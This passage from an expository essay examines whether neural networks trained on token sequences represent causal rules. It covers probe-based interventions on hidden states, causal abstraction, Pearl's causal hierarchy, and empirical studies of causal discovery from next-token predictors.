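That doesn't explain every failed edit, because legal moves still depend on colour in the version with easier placement and no colour changes. The researchers also replaced the whole hidden state at one layer with one computed from the desired board. This gave an edit score of +0.86 when they fitted the method to a single point in the game. The network could therefore respond to a change of colour, but editing along the probe's directions was the wrong way to make one.

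Replacing a whole state can mislead in the other direction. The researchers trained a similar network to predict what an observer sees of two moving discs. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities well, with an R² of 0.872. Shifting the state along the probe's directions failed, even though the probe's output then matched the intended position exactly. Replacing the whole state worked, with an edit score of +0.59. But the researchers' analysis of the layers suggests that the replacement supplied a partly finished picture of the next frame, so the success doesn't show that the network represents where the discs are.

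They argue that training pushes a network to form a separate variable only if prediction requires it. To test this, they trained a network on a coarser version of the scene in which the viewpoint changed from frame to frame, so one hidden state had to work for every possible view. The edit score for the probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. For the design of toy grammars, this suggests that a category is more likely to become a usable variable when several different predictions depend on it.

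### Sudoku and the choice of category

An intervention can also correct an experimenter's assumption about which categories a network uses. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles, and it completed 97.5% of unseen grids correctly. Linear probes of its hidden states identified the contents of cells with only about 80% accuracy, although one would expect the network to represent the digit in each cell, much as the Othello networks represent each square.

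In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit once. Probes on the middle layers detected with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box. These facts determine a cell's possible digits, because a digit is ruled out if it is already in the cell's row, column or box.

To test whether the network uses this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 partly filled grids and the next placement the network ranked highest in each. They ran the network again with that digit already in place. They then copied from this second run into the original run only the three directions that encode the digit's presence in the cell's row, column and box. The network should now treat the placement as illegal.

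The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. The score for the original placement averaged 16.8 before the change and fell by about 25 points at the fourth layer, where the effect was largest. At the third and fourth layers, the new top prediction was a legal placement on the original grid in 73–76% of cases, so the change didn't simply make the network guess.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the 99% figure may not be specific to them, because any sufficiently large disturbance could displace the top prediction. A random shift of the same size would be a useful comparison. A more specific test would check the other cells in the row. If the network treats the digit as present in the row, its scores for that digit should also fall in those cells, while its scores for other digits should change much less.

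### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses such tests to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An algorithm for the eight-token grammar could have one inner variable C, the category of the opening token, and the rule "predict N if C is M, and Q if C is P". A network implements this algorithm if there is a mapping between the variables and parts of its hidden state under which changing a variable and changing the corresponding part of the state always have matching effects.

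Researchers usually measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The four opening tokens can be paired as original and source in 16 ways. In eight of these pairs, both tokens have the same category, so the algorithm's answer doesn't change. A swap that has no effect on the network therefore scores 50%.

The average can also hide which inputs the account fails on. A score of 75% could mean that every swap works when the original token is m1 or p1, but that no swap between categories works when it is m2 or p2. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups whose hidden states are interchangeable. This shows for which inputs the algorithm describes the network.

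Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work had found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating the space of hidden states, which means describing the same vectors along new perpendicular axes. Assigning groups of individual units to the variables was not enough. The researchers trained the rotation to make the swaps succeed.

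### When the mapping does the work

If the mapping can be any reversible function, it can match a network to algorithms that seem unrelated to the network. For example, it can match the two-number network above to an algorithm that sorts the opening tokens into group A, {m1, p2}, and group B, {m2, p1}. The algorithm predicts N for an A token numbered 1 or a B token numbered 2, and Q otherwise. These predictions are right for all four tokens, but the algorithm has no variable for M and P.

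Each state (x, y) can also be described as (xy, y). The product xy is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. To give m1 the group of m2, the experimenter changes xy from 1 to −1 and leaves y at 1. Converting back gives x = −1 and y = 1, which is the state for p1, so the network predicts Q. The strange algorithm gives the same answer, since it now has a B token numbered 1. Every other swap matches too, so on this definition the network implements both algorithms. A rotation can't produce this match, because it can lower the probability of N after m1 to one half but no further.

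Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result. For any algorithm and any network, a mapping with a perfect match exists if:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same hidden state;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
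- the network solves the task.

Roughly, each hidden state identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and select a state that produces that answer. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so the match is little evidence about the network.

Their experiments show that training can find such mappings in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Juana". Pythia models with random weights can't do this, but flexible mappings between them and an algorithm that solves the task still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. On the task with two pairs of objects, such mappings exceeded 80% on a small network with random weights.

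One reply to this objection is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the match found by linear mappings improved roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. But the researchers know of no principle that justifies the restriction, and other researchers have found small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can do part of the task themselves.

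A better reply is that a flexible mapping may not generalize to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained one on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that a learned mapping will generalize.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the mapping between them is very complicated. They argue that the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it also helps to predict what the network will do with inputs outside the original test. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows. A mapping that only stores the right answer for each familiar combination gives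 us no basis for that prediction.

This reply is convincing for toy grammars because it is easy to apply. In a grammar with 50 M tokens and 50 P tokens, an experimenter could compute the direction between the categories from 40 of each, chosen without looking at the effect on the output, and then run the swaps on the other ten of each. A mapping that only stored answers for the first 80 tokens would fail on the remaining 20. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of any success came from the method itself.

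## Why the same sequences can have different causes

Changing a network's hidden states can't reveal whether M causes N, because programs with different causes can write the same training sequences.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Each level requires more detailed information than the one below, as Shpitser and Pearl (2008) explain in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, associate the levels with seeing, doing and imagining. They illustrate them with an invented population of patients:

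1. **Seeing: what goes with what?** Of the patients who took a certain drug, 74% survived. Of those who didn't, 32% survived.
2. **Doing: what happens if someone sets a variable?** If officials gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive. If they gave it to nobody, 40% would.
3. **Imagining: what would have happened otherwise?** Of the patients who died without the drug, about 2% would have survived with it.

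The drug saves every patient with a natural resistance to the disease and kills every other patient. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so it helps most of the people who take it. The drug therefore looks good in the records, even though giving it to everyone would be disastrous.

A structural causal model makes all three kinds of question precise. It is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and noise, together with probabilities for the noise. To answer a question about seeing, we run the equations many times and look only at the runs in which, for example, the patient took the drug. To answer a question about doing, we replace the equation for taking the drug with a constant, leave the other equations alone, and run them again. Pearl writes the probability of survival as P(survival | drug) in the first case and P(survival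 | do(drug)) in the second.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) sets out three steps for answering questions about imagining. We first work out which noise values fit what actually happened, then replace the equation as before, and finally run the model again with those noise values.

### Three generators for the eight sequences

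Here are three programs that could have written the eight-token training text. Whenever a program chooses among several tokens, they are equally likely.

- **Forward.** The program draws the first token from m1, m2, p1 and p2. If it is an M, the program then draws an N token. If it is a P, the program draws a Q token.
- **Backward.** The program draws the second token from n1, n2, q1 and q2. It then draws an M token to go before an N, or a P token to go before a Q.
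- **Hidden coin.** The program tosses a coin that never appears in the text. On heads it draws an M token and an N token, and on tails a P token and a Q token.

The forward and backward programs give each of the eight sequences a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The hidden coin gives each one 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. None of the programs produces any other sequence.

Suppose someone sets the first token to m1 from outside, replacing the step that would have chosen it and leaving the other steps unchanged. In the forward program, the next step reads m1 and draws an N. In the backward program, the second token was chosen before the first, so it is an N only half the time. With the hidden coin, the second token is an N only if the coin came up heads, which also happens half the time.

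| Generator | Chance of N when we see m1 first | Chance of N when we set the first token to m1 | Chance of M when we set the second token to n1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Backward | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hidden coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"M causes N" is true only of the forward program. Setting the second token, but not the first, can distinguish the backward program from the hidden coin.

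A perfect next-token predictor gives N a probability of 1 after m1 in all three cases. All three programs also generate any given training file with the same probability. If we train on a file from the same starting weights and in the same way, we get the same final weights whichever program generated it. The clusters, the held-out scores and the results of every change to a hidden state will then be identical, so none of them can be evidence for one program over another.

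The same problem arises with counterfactuals. Suppose two versions of the forward program both toss a coin to choose the number on the second token. In version one, heads always means number 1. In version two, heads means number 1 after an M and number 2 after a P. If the program wrote m1 n1, the coin came up heads. Had the first token been p1, version one would have written q1 and version two would have written q2. No experiment that sets tokens can distinguish the versions, because q1 and q2 are equally likely after p1 in both.

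### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next without further assumptions. "Almost never" here means that a structural causal model picked at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist between doing and imagining, for example when one variable copies another.

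Observed probabilities alone never determine the effects of interventions. For any model whose variables depend on one another, the proof gives a second model with the same observed probabilities, in which a single hidden variable determines all the others. The hidden coin model is an example.

Two variables can be uncorrelated even when one affects the other. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. The treatment may do nothing. But it may also be that a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment, and none of them take it. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

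The theorem still applies to more powerful networks. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduces a type of neural network that can represent the answers of any structural causal model at all three levels. The paper proves that fitting such a network to observed data still doesn't determine the effects of interventions, because other networks of the same type fit the data equally well and predict different effects.

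Grouping the tokens into categories doesn't reveal the causal rule either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models whose variables summarise more detailed ones. If we replace every token in the eight-token text with its category, all three programs still produce the same two strings, M N and P Q, each half the time. A network with perfect clusters is therefore no closer to the causal rule than one that treats every token separately.

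The theorem means that causal inference requires adding something to the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against misreading it as proof that causal inference is impossible. Each of the main replies to the three-generator argument is a proposal for what to add.

### Time order and hidden common causes

A cause can't come after its effect, so if we know that the program wrote the first token before it chose the second, we can rule out the backward program. We can't infer this from the order of the text alone, since a poet may choose the rhyme first and then write the line that leads up to it.

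Time order can't rule out the hidden coin, because the program tosses it before writing either token. The rival models with a single hidden variable also fit any time order, since none of their observed variables affects another.

Hidden common causes are familiar from ordinary data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses the strong correlation (0.79) between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. It gives two models, one in which chocolate consumption produces laureates and one in which national wealth produces both chocolate consumption and laureates. Each fits the data reasonably well, and we prefer the second because of what we already know about chocolate.

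The same thing can happen in a sequence model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's games learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is correct for those games. But if the model then chooses a box without knowing where the prize is, it still predicts a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is 1/2.

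Ortega and colleagues trace the error to treating a choice as if it were an observation. Unlike the model's own choice, the expert's choice is evidence of where the prize was. They add that 1 would be the right answer if opening a box determined where the prize went. That game would produce the same records of boxes and prizes. The two games correspond to the hidden coin and the forward program, and we have to know which one we are playing to act correctly.

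The error disappears if the model also receives the location of the prize. In the eight-token grammar, however, printing the coin at the start of each sequence wouldn't be enough. Heads would always come with an M, so we still couldn't tell whether the coin or the M caused the N. We would also need some sequences in which heads came with a P.

### If "the rule" means the program

A defender of the causal claim might reply that "the causal rule" just means the program that generated the strings, that this program did cause them, and that the network has learned its rule.

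A network can learn a "rule" in the sense of a pattern in the program's output, such as "an N always follows an M". But all three programs produce the same pattern, so calling it "causal" adds nothing. The network also can't have discovered a "rule" in the sense of the program's steps, because any of the three programs could have produced the text. Calling a rule "causal" adds something only if the claim covers what would happen if someone set a token or changed a step. The experimenter knows this from having written the program, but the training data doesn't include it.

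*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues that training on varied text resembles an experiment in which a scientist changes one circumstance at a time. In sentences about translating the English word "dog" into German, replacing "German" with "French" changes the next word from "Hund" to "chien", but replacing "word" with "token" doesn't change it. A network that treats the wrong words as relevant makes larger errors, so training pushes it to rely on the words that make a difference.

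Pietsch argues that this also protects a network from accidental correlations. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and people wear raincoats 95% of the time when the street is wet. A network that has information about both rain and raincoats should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would add errors.

This is a plausible account of how training separates useful tokens from useless ones, but it identifies causes only if they are in the text. If the text mentioned raincoats but never rain, the network would rely on the raincoats. In text from the hidden-coin program, m1 and m2 are followed by an N, and p1 is followed by a Q. By this method, the category of the first token makes a difference, although setting it has no effect on the second token. Pietsch himself describes causal relationships as essentially those that let us manipulate the outcome, so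 by his description this relationship isn't causal.

Pietsch's homogeneity condition is meant to prevent such mistakes. It requires that nothing else that matters differ between the cases we compare. The hidden-coin program violates it, since the coin always differs between a sequence with m1 and a sequence with p1. But for language models, Pietsch reduces the condition to the assumption that the text so far determines at least fairly stable probabilities for the next token, which the hidden-coin program fully satisfies. This weaker condition is enough for good prediction but not for the causal conclusion, which needs the original condition.

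Pietsch also accepts that his method doesn't distinguish causal connections from others, such as those that hold by definition. He considers this an advantage for modelling language, which mixes both kinds, but it is a limitation for a claim specifically about causal rules.

### Causes from observation plus assumptions

Scientists do infer causes from observations alone, by adding assumptions. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values of several quantities measured over time. They then estimated how sensitive each prediction was to each past value. They prove that sensitivities of this kind reveal exactly which past values are direct causes, given four main assumptions:

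1. Hidden variables don't create false links between the observed ones.
2. No variable affects another within the same time step.
3. The stretch of past values is long enough to include every direct cause.
4. Every causal link leaves a trace in the data, so that no two influences cancel out exactly. This is called faithfulness.

In simulations with known causes, their method did at least as well as established ones. They concentrate on cases without hidden common causes, and list hidden variables and effects within a time step as limitations. *TTCD* (2026), which proposes another method for time series, compares existing methods by similar assumptions, including that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes.

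In the eight-token grammar, the first assumption rules out the hidden coin and time order rules out the backward program, so only the forward program remains. The inference is valid, but the network hasn't changed. The proof by Wang, Wang and Huang works for any model that fits the probabilities, whether or not it is a transformer. The causal conclusion depends on both the network's predictions and an assumption about hidden causes that those predictions can't confirm.

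Toy grammars also tend to violate faithfulness, because their rules have no exceptions. Suppose every sequence gets a third token, from a category R after M N and from a category S after P Q. Even if we know the time order and that there are no hidden causes, the third token might depend on the first token or on the second. If we set the second token to q1 after m1, a program that uses the first token continues with an R, and a program that uses the second continues with an S. The ordinary sequences never contain an M followed by a Q, so we can't tell from them which program produced them.

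An experimenter can tell the possible causes apart by adding exceptions to the grammar. If the program let a Q follow an M in a tenth of the sequences, the third tokens in those sequences would show which earlier token mattered. A noisy grammar can therefore be better than a clean one for studying causes, although its clusters are less tidy.

### Text that describes causes

Training data can also state causal facts directly. With suitable assumptions, a scientist can infer from measurements in different places that higher altitude lowers temperature, but an encyclopedia states it outright. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, since the causal assumptions that the theorem requires may already be in the text. They suspect that language models answer causal questions correctly when they can recite such statements, and so call them "causal parrots". Such models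 will also learn false statements, which would explain why their answers are only sometimes right.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) takes the stricter view that a language model trained only on passively collected text can't go beyond the first level by its own workings. This is too strong if the text includes reports of experiments. For example, the sentence "When we set the first token to m1, the second was a Q half the time" is an ordinary observation for a model that reads it, but it contains a second-level fact about the tokens. Zečević and colleagues accept that it doesn't matter where the fact came from when answering a causal question.

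The loophole doesn't apply to a typical toy grammar, because the training text contains only strings, with no descriptions of how they were produced. If the data also record what happened when someone set tokens from outside the program, the three programs produce different data, and a network can learn the difference.

### What "causal grammar" means in cognitive science

Researchers who conclude that a network has discovered the "causal grammar" behind its data are using a term with an established meaning in cognitive science. *Learning Causal Laws* (Tenenbaum and Niyogi, 2003) defines a causal grammar as a set of classes and rules about which classes can cause which. In its three-class example, behaviours can cause diseases, and diseases can cause symptoms.

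This grammar generates many possible networks of causes, in which particular behaviours lead to particular diseases, and excludes others. It doesn't contain specific facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. The grammar helps people learn. Someone who has it in mind and notices that factory workers often have chest pain will look for a disease that connects the two, rather than conclude that factory work causes chest pain directly. If no known disease fits, they may suspect an unknown one.

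*Intuitive Theories as Grammars for Causal Inference* (Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Niyogi, 2007) compares a causal theory, which generates events and guides how we infer their causes, to the grammar of a language, which generates sentences and guides how we interpret them.

*Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) divides such a theory into three parts: the kinds of things that exist, which relations between them are plausible, and the form those relations take. The paper illustrates its use with Edmond Halley, who noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths. Under Newton's physics, these could have been three comets on open paths or one comet on a closed orbit. The similar paths and the regular intervals of about 76 years favoured a single comet, and Halley correctly predicted its return in 1758.

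Clusters of tokens could supply at most the first of these parts. Tenenbaum and Niyogi give the example of a network in which symptoms cause diseases, where the classes stay the same but the grammar changes. The three programs for the eight-token text differ in the same way. All have the classes M, N, P and Q, but M leads to N in one, N leads to M in another, and a hidden variable leads to both in the third.

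People can learn a causal grammar of this kind, including its classes, from experience. Tenenbaum and Niyogi showed eleven people identical-looking squares on a screen, labelled with arbitrary letters. Some squares lit up when they touched certain others. The squares belonged to two classes, unknown to the participants, and every square in the first class lit up every square in the second. The participants had to discover the classes and the law together, since neither makes sense without the other.

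After three squares, the participants described what individual squares did. By the end, nine of the eleven participants described groups of squares. They could also classify a new square from a single touch. In one late test, they saw a new square light up when it touched a member of the first class. Their confidence rose from 5.2 to 8.8 out of 10 that another member of that class would also light it up.

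Tenenbaum and Niyogi explain the need for more squares by counting the networks each grammar allows. With three squares, the true grammar allows 7 networks, while a grammar in which any square can light up any other allows 64. Observing one of the 7 is therefore only mild evidence for the true grammar. With twelve squares, the evidence favours it by a factor of more than ten billion.

The participants had an advantage over a network that reads finished strings, because they chose which squares to bring together. If one square lit up when they moved another against it, they had produced the effect themselves. A list of squares that tended to light up together would not have shown them the direction of the links.

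## Experiments that test for causal knowledge

A network trained on finished strings can't set variables itself, but its training text can include reports of what happened when someone else did. An experimenter can then test the network on settings that the text never described.

### Turning causal models into strings

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, wrote a text of this kind. They started from structural causal models with four variables, V₁ to V₄, each computed from the ones before it:

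V_j = U_j + w_jj + (the sum of w_ij · V_i over all i < j).

U_j is random noise, w_jj is a constant, and w_ij is the effect of V_i on V_j. Each of the ten w's is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Every model has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as "A R T Q".

The text contains two types of string. A data string names a model, lists up to two interventions, such as setting V₃ to −1.5, and gives one random sample of the variables under those interventions. An inference string names a model and lists one or two observed values and up to two interventions. It also gives the mean and standard deviation of each variable's counterfactual value, which is the value the variable would have had under the interventions, given what was observed.

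A two-variable model shows what these answers require. Suppose V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and we observe V₁ = 1.0 and V₂ = 1.3. The noise U₂ must have been 0.3, so if someone had set V₁ to −2, V₂ would have been −1.7. A network that used the equations but not the observation would answer −2.

A network that confused observing a variable with setting it would make larger errors. If we observe that V₂ is 3, our best estimate of V₁ is 1.5, because the two noise terms are equally likely to have raised V₂. But if someone sets V₂ to 3, our best estimate of V₁ is still 0.

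Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen models, the training text contained only data strings, so over 300 passes the network read about 3,000 samples from each model but no answer to a counterfactual question about any of them. The researchers then gave the network 10,000 unfinished inference strings and compared its answers with the exact ones.

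| Models in the question | Network's average error in the mean | Error from always giving the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and inference strings in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

If the questions covered all the models evenly, only about 170 concerned the 1,000 held-out models, so the estimate in the second row is less certain than the one in the first. But even the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.030.

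This result rules out the possibility that the network had memorized the answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have combined what it learned about each model from the data strings with an inference method it learned from other models. The arbitrary names matter because names that followed the order of the weights would have let the network work out a model's equations without using the data strings.

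### Decoding and editing the equations

The researchers then looked for the equations inside the network by training linear decoders to predict each of the ten weights w from the hidden state at the last letter of a model's name. They used 57,049 models for training and another 1,000 for testing. In the first two layers, the decoders did little better than the 33% expected by chance. At the best layer for each weight, accuracy ranged from 50% for the constant in the equation for V₄ to 100% for the one in the equation for V₁.

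The network must encode more about the equations than the decoders could recover. If it often used the wrong constant for V₄, its predictions of V₄ would often be off by about 1, far more than the average error of 0.017. It may store the rest in a form that a linear decoder can't read, or at other positions in the string.

The researchers edited the network's hidden states to test whether it uses the information that the decoders read. In an example from the short conference version of the paper, they asked the network a counterfactual question about the causal model "A R T Q", in which V₁ has no direct effect on V₂. They adjusted the hidden state in the third layer until the decoder read that effect as 1 instead of 0. The network's predictions for the four variables then matched the exact answers for a causal model with that effect set to 1.

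This test is more demanding than changing a prediction from N to Q, because the new answers have to match specific numbers. At that layer, the decoder identified this effect correctly in only 40% of the test models, so a change in its reading is little evidence that the edit changed the network's version of the equation. The match with the exact answers is much better evidence, but a single example doesn't show how often such edits succeed.

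### What the training text supplied

Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively received data can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that passively received data need not be observational. They give the example of someone reading *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who doesn't intervene in anything but reads that Alice drank from a bottle and shrank. The reader also sees Alice reason that eating a cake will get her into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller.

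*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that a system trained only on passive data can learn strategies for discovering causes and use them once it can intervene. Explanations in the training data helped. The paper adds that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and that hidden common causes remain a challenge for passive learners.

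The experiment doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text describes interventions and, for 58,049 of the models, also includes answers to counterfactual questions. The network inferred particular equations from data, but it learned how to answer counterfactual questions from examples.

The choice of models also made the task easier. All of them have the same causal order, independent noise terms, and no hidden common causes, so an analyst can determine the weights from observations alone by regressing each variable on the ones before it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network needed the reported interventions. Training another network on data strings without interventions would test whether it did. Butkus and Kriegeskorte say that future work should go beyond this family of models.

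In their experiment, the network could learn each model's equations over many passes through the data. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), also presented at NeurIPS, studies networks that have to infer the relationship from the prompt. The prompt contains several pairs of x and y, followed by a different x for one of those pairs. The network has to predict what y would have been in that pair.

Suppose y is 2x plus noise and the chosen pair is x = 1, y = 2.3. If x had been 3, y would have been 6.3, because the noise of 0.3 stays the same. An ordinary forecast for x = 3 would be 6, so the two answers distinguish counterfactual inference from prediction. The network doesn't have to represent the noise separately, since it can add 2 × (3 − 1) to the old y. Because the question specifies that x causes y, a correct answer doesn't show that the network discovered the causal direction.

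### A causal readout that failed its controls

Other researchers ask the network no questions and try to read causes directly from its weights. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, began with a promising result of this kind and then tested it themselves. They had trained Mamba, a type of sequence network, to predict the next values of several quantities measured over time. One matrix, W_in, carries the measurements into the network, and another, W_out, turns its internal vector into forecasts. They multiplied the two and ignored the signs:

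S = |W_out · W_in|.

They interpreted each entry of S as the strength of the link from one quantity to another. On simulated data, S seemed to recover the links reliably. Adding data from interventions seemed to help this method more than it helped lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The difference was significant in all twelve settings (p < 0.00001).

They looked for "Granger-causal" links, in which past values of one quantity improve forecasts of another. This is a claim about prediction, which is weaker than a claim about what would happen if someone set the first quantity. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a real link receives a higher value than an absent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested the result with five sets of controls.

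A linear network matched or beat Mamba on all six simulated datasets. It scored 0.99 to Mamba's 0.93 with ten randomly linked variables, and 0.94 to 0.52 on a chaotic system with three variables. This is expected because in a linear network W_out · W_in contains the coefficients of the forecast, so reading it amounts to ordinary regression. In Mamba, the same calculation skips everything between the first and last matrices. Its failure there therefore isn't evidence against the method of Wang, Wang and Huang, which measures how sensitive the whole network's forecasts are to each input.

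The network's readout recovered the causal links better than the best of several well-tuned regression methods in only six of 48 comparisons, and the network made better forecasts in none. On simulated systems with 20 variables, lasso scored 0.98 and the readout 0.73. These tests undermine the idea that the network finds causes as a by-product of forecasting well, since it was not even a strong forecaster here.

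Lorenz-96 is a standard system of equations whose true causal links are known, so results can be checked against them. PCMCI, an established method for finding causes in time series, scored 0.986 on it, and a simple Granger test scored 0.979. The Mamba readout scored 0.722.

The first answer key for the real climate data wrongly included causal links between two indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. The Granger test ranked first of six methods with that key, at 0.819, but last with a corrected key of three links, at 0.605. The Mamba readout rose from fourth to first after the correction. Lade and colleagues warn against reading even the corrected ranking as evidence of causal discovery.

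The original comparison added the intervention data to the observations, which also made the dataset larger. Lade and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of the apparent advantage to the larger size. Compared with an equally large set of observations, the intervention data improved the readout's score by only 0.03 to 0.05.

The original interventions replaced a variable with a new random number at every time step. When the researchers instead held the variable at a constant value, the readout's advantage over lasso was significant in 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002. When they added noise to the variable's usual value, the advantage was significant in 6 of 12 settings and averaged 0.008.

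Setting a variable at random is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and randomized trials depend on it, although Lade and colleagues regard the constant setting as the standard intervention. A better reason to discount the original advantage is that random settings made lasso worse, lowering its score by 0.19 with ten variables. Lasso modeled the random values as depending on the other variables, which had no influence on them. An analyst who knew which values had been set could have left out a variable's set values when estimating its causes.

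The remaining benefit of intervention data was not specific to the network, because such data also helped the Granger test, an established causal method. It improved the readout's score by 0.026 to 0.054 and the Granger test's score by 0.040 with 20 variables and 0.095 with 30.

A few narrower findings held up. In one setting with 20 variables and mildly non-linear data, the readout beat the best regression by 0.121 on average. It also improved more than lasso with additional observations and tolerated randomly set values better. Lade and colleagues present these as properties of the readout and do not recommend using it to find causes.

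The original advantage had appeared with 5 random starting points and again with 20. Adding runs made the result look more certain, but it could not show that one dataset was larger than the other.

### Causal graphs from a predictor's probabilities

A network's predictions can be a better source of causal links than its weights. *TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) starts with a network trained to predict the next event in a log, such as a car's record of fault codes. To test whether one event led to the next, it compares the network's probability for the later event with and without information about the earlier one. The size of the change is the information gain. For events further apart, it replaces the events in between with random ones, so that the earlier event can't affect the later one through them.

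TRACE infers causes from information gain under assumptions much like those of Wang, Wang and Huang, namely that the log records events in the right order and that no hidden variable influences several of them. It also needs the network's probabilities to be close to the true ones, and it needs a stronger form of faithfulness, in which every real causal link changes the probabilities by more than the network's error.

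Math and Lienhart tested TRACE on simulated sequences with 1,000 types of event. They established the true causal links by randomizing events and measuring the effect on later ones. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method finds. TRACE scored 0.91. The best alternative, which used the same network but looked only at the change in the probability of the later event, scored 0.69. Links read from the attention weights of another network scored 0.50.

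They also prove that the method's error disappears as the network's probabilities approach the true ones, but the guarantee is weak at the network's accuracy in the experiment. If the network's error, measured as a KL divergence (a standard distance between probability distributions), is 0.05, their formula allows an error of 1.14 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the estimated information. One event can't provide more than 0.69 nats about whether another occurs, and the experiment counted any link above 0.00003 nats as real. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good result in the simulation.

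A follow-up, *seq2cause* (Math, 2026), tightens the bound by counting only the network's error on the event in question. It also extends the method to causes of outcomes such as vehicle failures. In real logs with 29,100 types of event, 58% of the causes the method reported for individual vehicles were on lists compiled by experts, and it found 36% of the causes on those lists. Some lists were incomplete, so the 58% figure may be too low.

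Pooling many sequences also caused small errors in the network's probabilities to add up. In simulations, the method ended up reporting nearly every possible link, and only 4.2% of the reported links were real. After a correction for these errors, 81.5% of the reported links were real, but the method found only 54.6% of all real links.

Math writes that "every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine". This claim leaves out the assumptions, which matter even in the eight-token grammar. When m1 comes first, the probability that n1 comes next rises from 1/4 to 1/2, an information gain of 0.14 nats. The method would therefore report a link from m1 to n1 whether the forward program, the backward program or the hidden coin had produced the text, although the link would be real only for the forward program.

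*Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from ordered tokens if the sequences satisfy standard causal assumptions. Math and Lienhart presented their method at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference website gives the title as *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, but their university's catalogue has *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*. "Reveals" is more accurate because the analyst has to add assumptions to infer causes from the network's probabilities. For safety-critical uses, Math and Lienhart advise treating the graphs as hypotheses for experts to check.

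### A direct test for the eight-token grammar

To test for causal knowledge, an experimenter has to ask questions whose answers differ under rival causal models. Mohammadpour and Franke's common-cause experiment shows why accurate predictions are not enough. Changing the token for the cause changed the predicted probabilities for an effect by 0.56, close to the true average of 0.60, while the other effect made almost no difference once the cause was known. But exactly the same probabilities could come from a chain in which one "effect" influences the "cause", which then influences the other "effect".

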